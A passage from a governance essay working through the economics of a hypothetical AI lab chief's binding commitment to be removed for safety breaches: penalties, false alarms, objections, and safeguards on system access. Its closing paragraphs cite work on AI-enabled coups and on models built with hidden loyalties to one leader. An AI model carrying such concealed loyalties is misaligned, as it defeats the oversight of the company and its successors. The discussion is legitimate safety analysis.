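In the model from the opening section, Dunn keeps her promise only if the chance of enforcement, p, is at least B / (B + L), where B is her gain from staying and L is the penalty.

Suppose that keeping control is worth $100 billion to her. With a penalty of $1 billion, the chance of enforcement would have to be 99%. Raising the penalty to $10 billion only brings this down to 91%. Rearranging the formula gives the penalty needed for any given chance of enforcement:

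L ≥ B(1 − p) / p

The figures below are illustrations, and the chances of enforcement are guesses.

| Form of commitment | Chance of enforcement | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | 10% | $900 billion |
| Resignation held by a trustee | 30% | $233 billion |
| Protected charter clause plus resignation | 95% | $5.3 billion |

Dunn's whole stake in the company is worth $150 billion, which is not enough to back either the pledge or the letter on its own. To back the charter clause, she would need to stake about 3.5% of her shares. She could put these in trust now, to go to charity if she defied a valid certificate. A simple promise to pay would be riskier, since courts often refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment for breaking a contract.

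The 95% figure holds only if she stays removed. If her staff and investors would bring her back three times out of ten, it falls to about 67%, and the penalty she needs rises to roughly $50 billion.

### The price of false alarms

A clause strong enough to hold Dunn against her will would also hold her when the certifier was wrong. As an illustration, suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a wrongful trigger, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of at least one in ten years is then

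1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or about 40%. At 1% a year it would be just under 10%. Nobody knows the real rate, but it should be lower for a certificate from two doctors than for a disputed finding of misconduct.

As an equally rough estimate, suppose that wrongly and permanently stripping Dunn of control would cost the company $20 billion in lost staff and business. If the chance of a wrongful trigger is 5% a year, the expected cost is $1 billion a year. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance each year that she evades the rules, and that the clause catches four out of five such cases. Wrongful triggers would then be about six times as common as correct ones, and the clause would be worth having only if each correct trigger prevented more than $125 billion of damage.

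Some people who worry about advanced AI would consider $125 billion a low estimate of the damage a reckless chief could do. But a clause that mostly produces false alarms would be hard to defend to anyone else, and probably to Dunn.

A temporary first step would cost far less. If a wrongful trigger only suspended her extra votes for 30 days, at a cost of $1 billion, and the court then corrected every mistake, the damage prevented would need to exceed only about $6 billion. The actual figure would be higher, because courts won't correct every mistake and a month without a clear leader could be dangerous. Even so, it seems better to suspend her votes early on weaker evidence, with an easy way to reverse the decision, than to wait for proof and remove her permanently.

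A laboratory chief who stepped aside because of illness could regain her votes once doctors certified her recovery. There is less reason to return them after proven evasion, and an automatic return would let her wait out the penalty.

### Objections to signing

Whoever holds Dunn's letter might use it to get favours from her. She can remove most of that risk by publishing the text and letting the holder deliver it only with a certificate from the panel. The panel's members would still have some leverage, because they could hint that an investigation was coming. Fixed terms, written reasons and a ban on later jobs with the company or its rivals would reduce that leverage but can't eliminate it, since Dunn is trying to give somebody power over her.

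A rival could feed the panel false evidence, or a government could pressure it to remove a chief who had refused a military contract. Requiring proof of specific conduct, checked by a court, should stop a clumsy attempt by a competitor. It would do less against a determined government, but governments already have other ways to pressure a laboratory. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that two of Anthropic's models were suspended for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. Dunn's clause would give officials another way to apply pressure, which is a real drawback if she is the person most willing to resist them.

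Competition is a weaker objection to such a commitment than to a pause. According to Nolan, experts think no company can credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would gain ground. A company can replace its chief without slowing down, unless she is unusually hard to replace. If Dunn still worries about binding herself while rivals stay free, she could commit to signing once the other laboratories' chiefs do, a conditional approach that AI Lab Watch suggests for costly safety measures. But her commitment might never take effect, because those chiefs include Musk and Zuckerberg, who might never sign.

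Her successor could also be worse. He may have helped her evade the rules, or the board may choose someone who cares less about safety, so it matters what happens to her votes. If the charter cancels the extra votes, control passes to ordinary investors, who may want the company to release its models faster. A trust that votes her shares can choose directors with the company's purpose in mind, though this depends on the trustees' judgment. Dunn could name an interim successor in advance, but the panel should be able to reject anyone involved in the breach.

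The boards of Anthropic and OpenAI can already dismiss the chief, but a pledge could still help directors and staff by establishing in advance what counts as a breach. OpenAI's directors had no list of breaches in 2023, and in the letter that Fan and Nguyen quote, employees attacked the process and called the directors incompetent. If the directors could have named a specific breach, such as a disabled safeguard, staff could at least have checked the facts themselves.

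The pledge would help even before any dismissal. If Dunn asked an engineer to switch off the logging, he would know that she had listed such a request as grounds for her own departure. He might refuse or report it, and he could expect colleagues to recognize the problem too. The pledge would need to state that the list does not limit the board's other powers, or Dunn could argue that anything not on it was allowed.

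Removing Dunn on paper will achieve little if people and machines keep taking her orders. Fan and Nguyen recount that in 2023, the day after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, sources were already saying the board wanted him back because of pressure from investors and employees. Dunn could ask her main investors and senior staff to acknowledge the arrangement when she signs it, and make sure no employee share sale depends on her staying. The investors and staff could still change their minds, but they could not say the directors had surprised them with it.

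Control of the systems needs its own safeguards, because removing Dunn under the charter would not cancel her passwords. The security team should suspend her access when it receives a certificate. Copying or altering the company's most capable models should always require two people, neither of whom she can appoint alone. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argued that AI could let a small group seize power without the many human helpers it once needed, and that someone might build systems with hidden loyalties to one leader. It recommended checking models for such loyalties. If Dunn's models had them, her successor might not be in control even with every vote and password.

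For now, a laboratory chief would still need her researchers. By McCandlish's account, METR concluded that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. If AI becomes able to, staff will find it harder to force a dismissed chief's return by threatening to leave, and harder to stop a chief who refuses to go.
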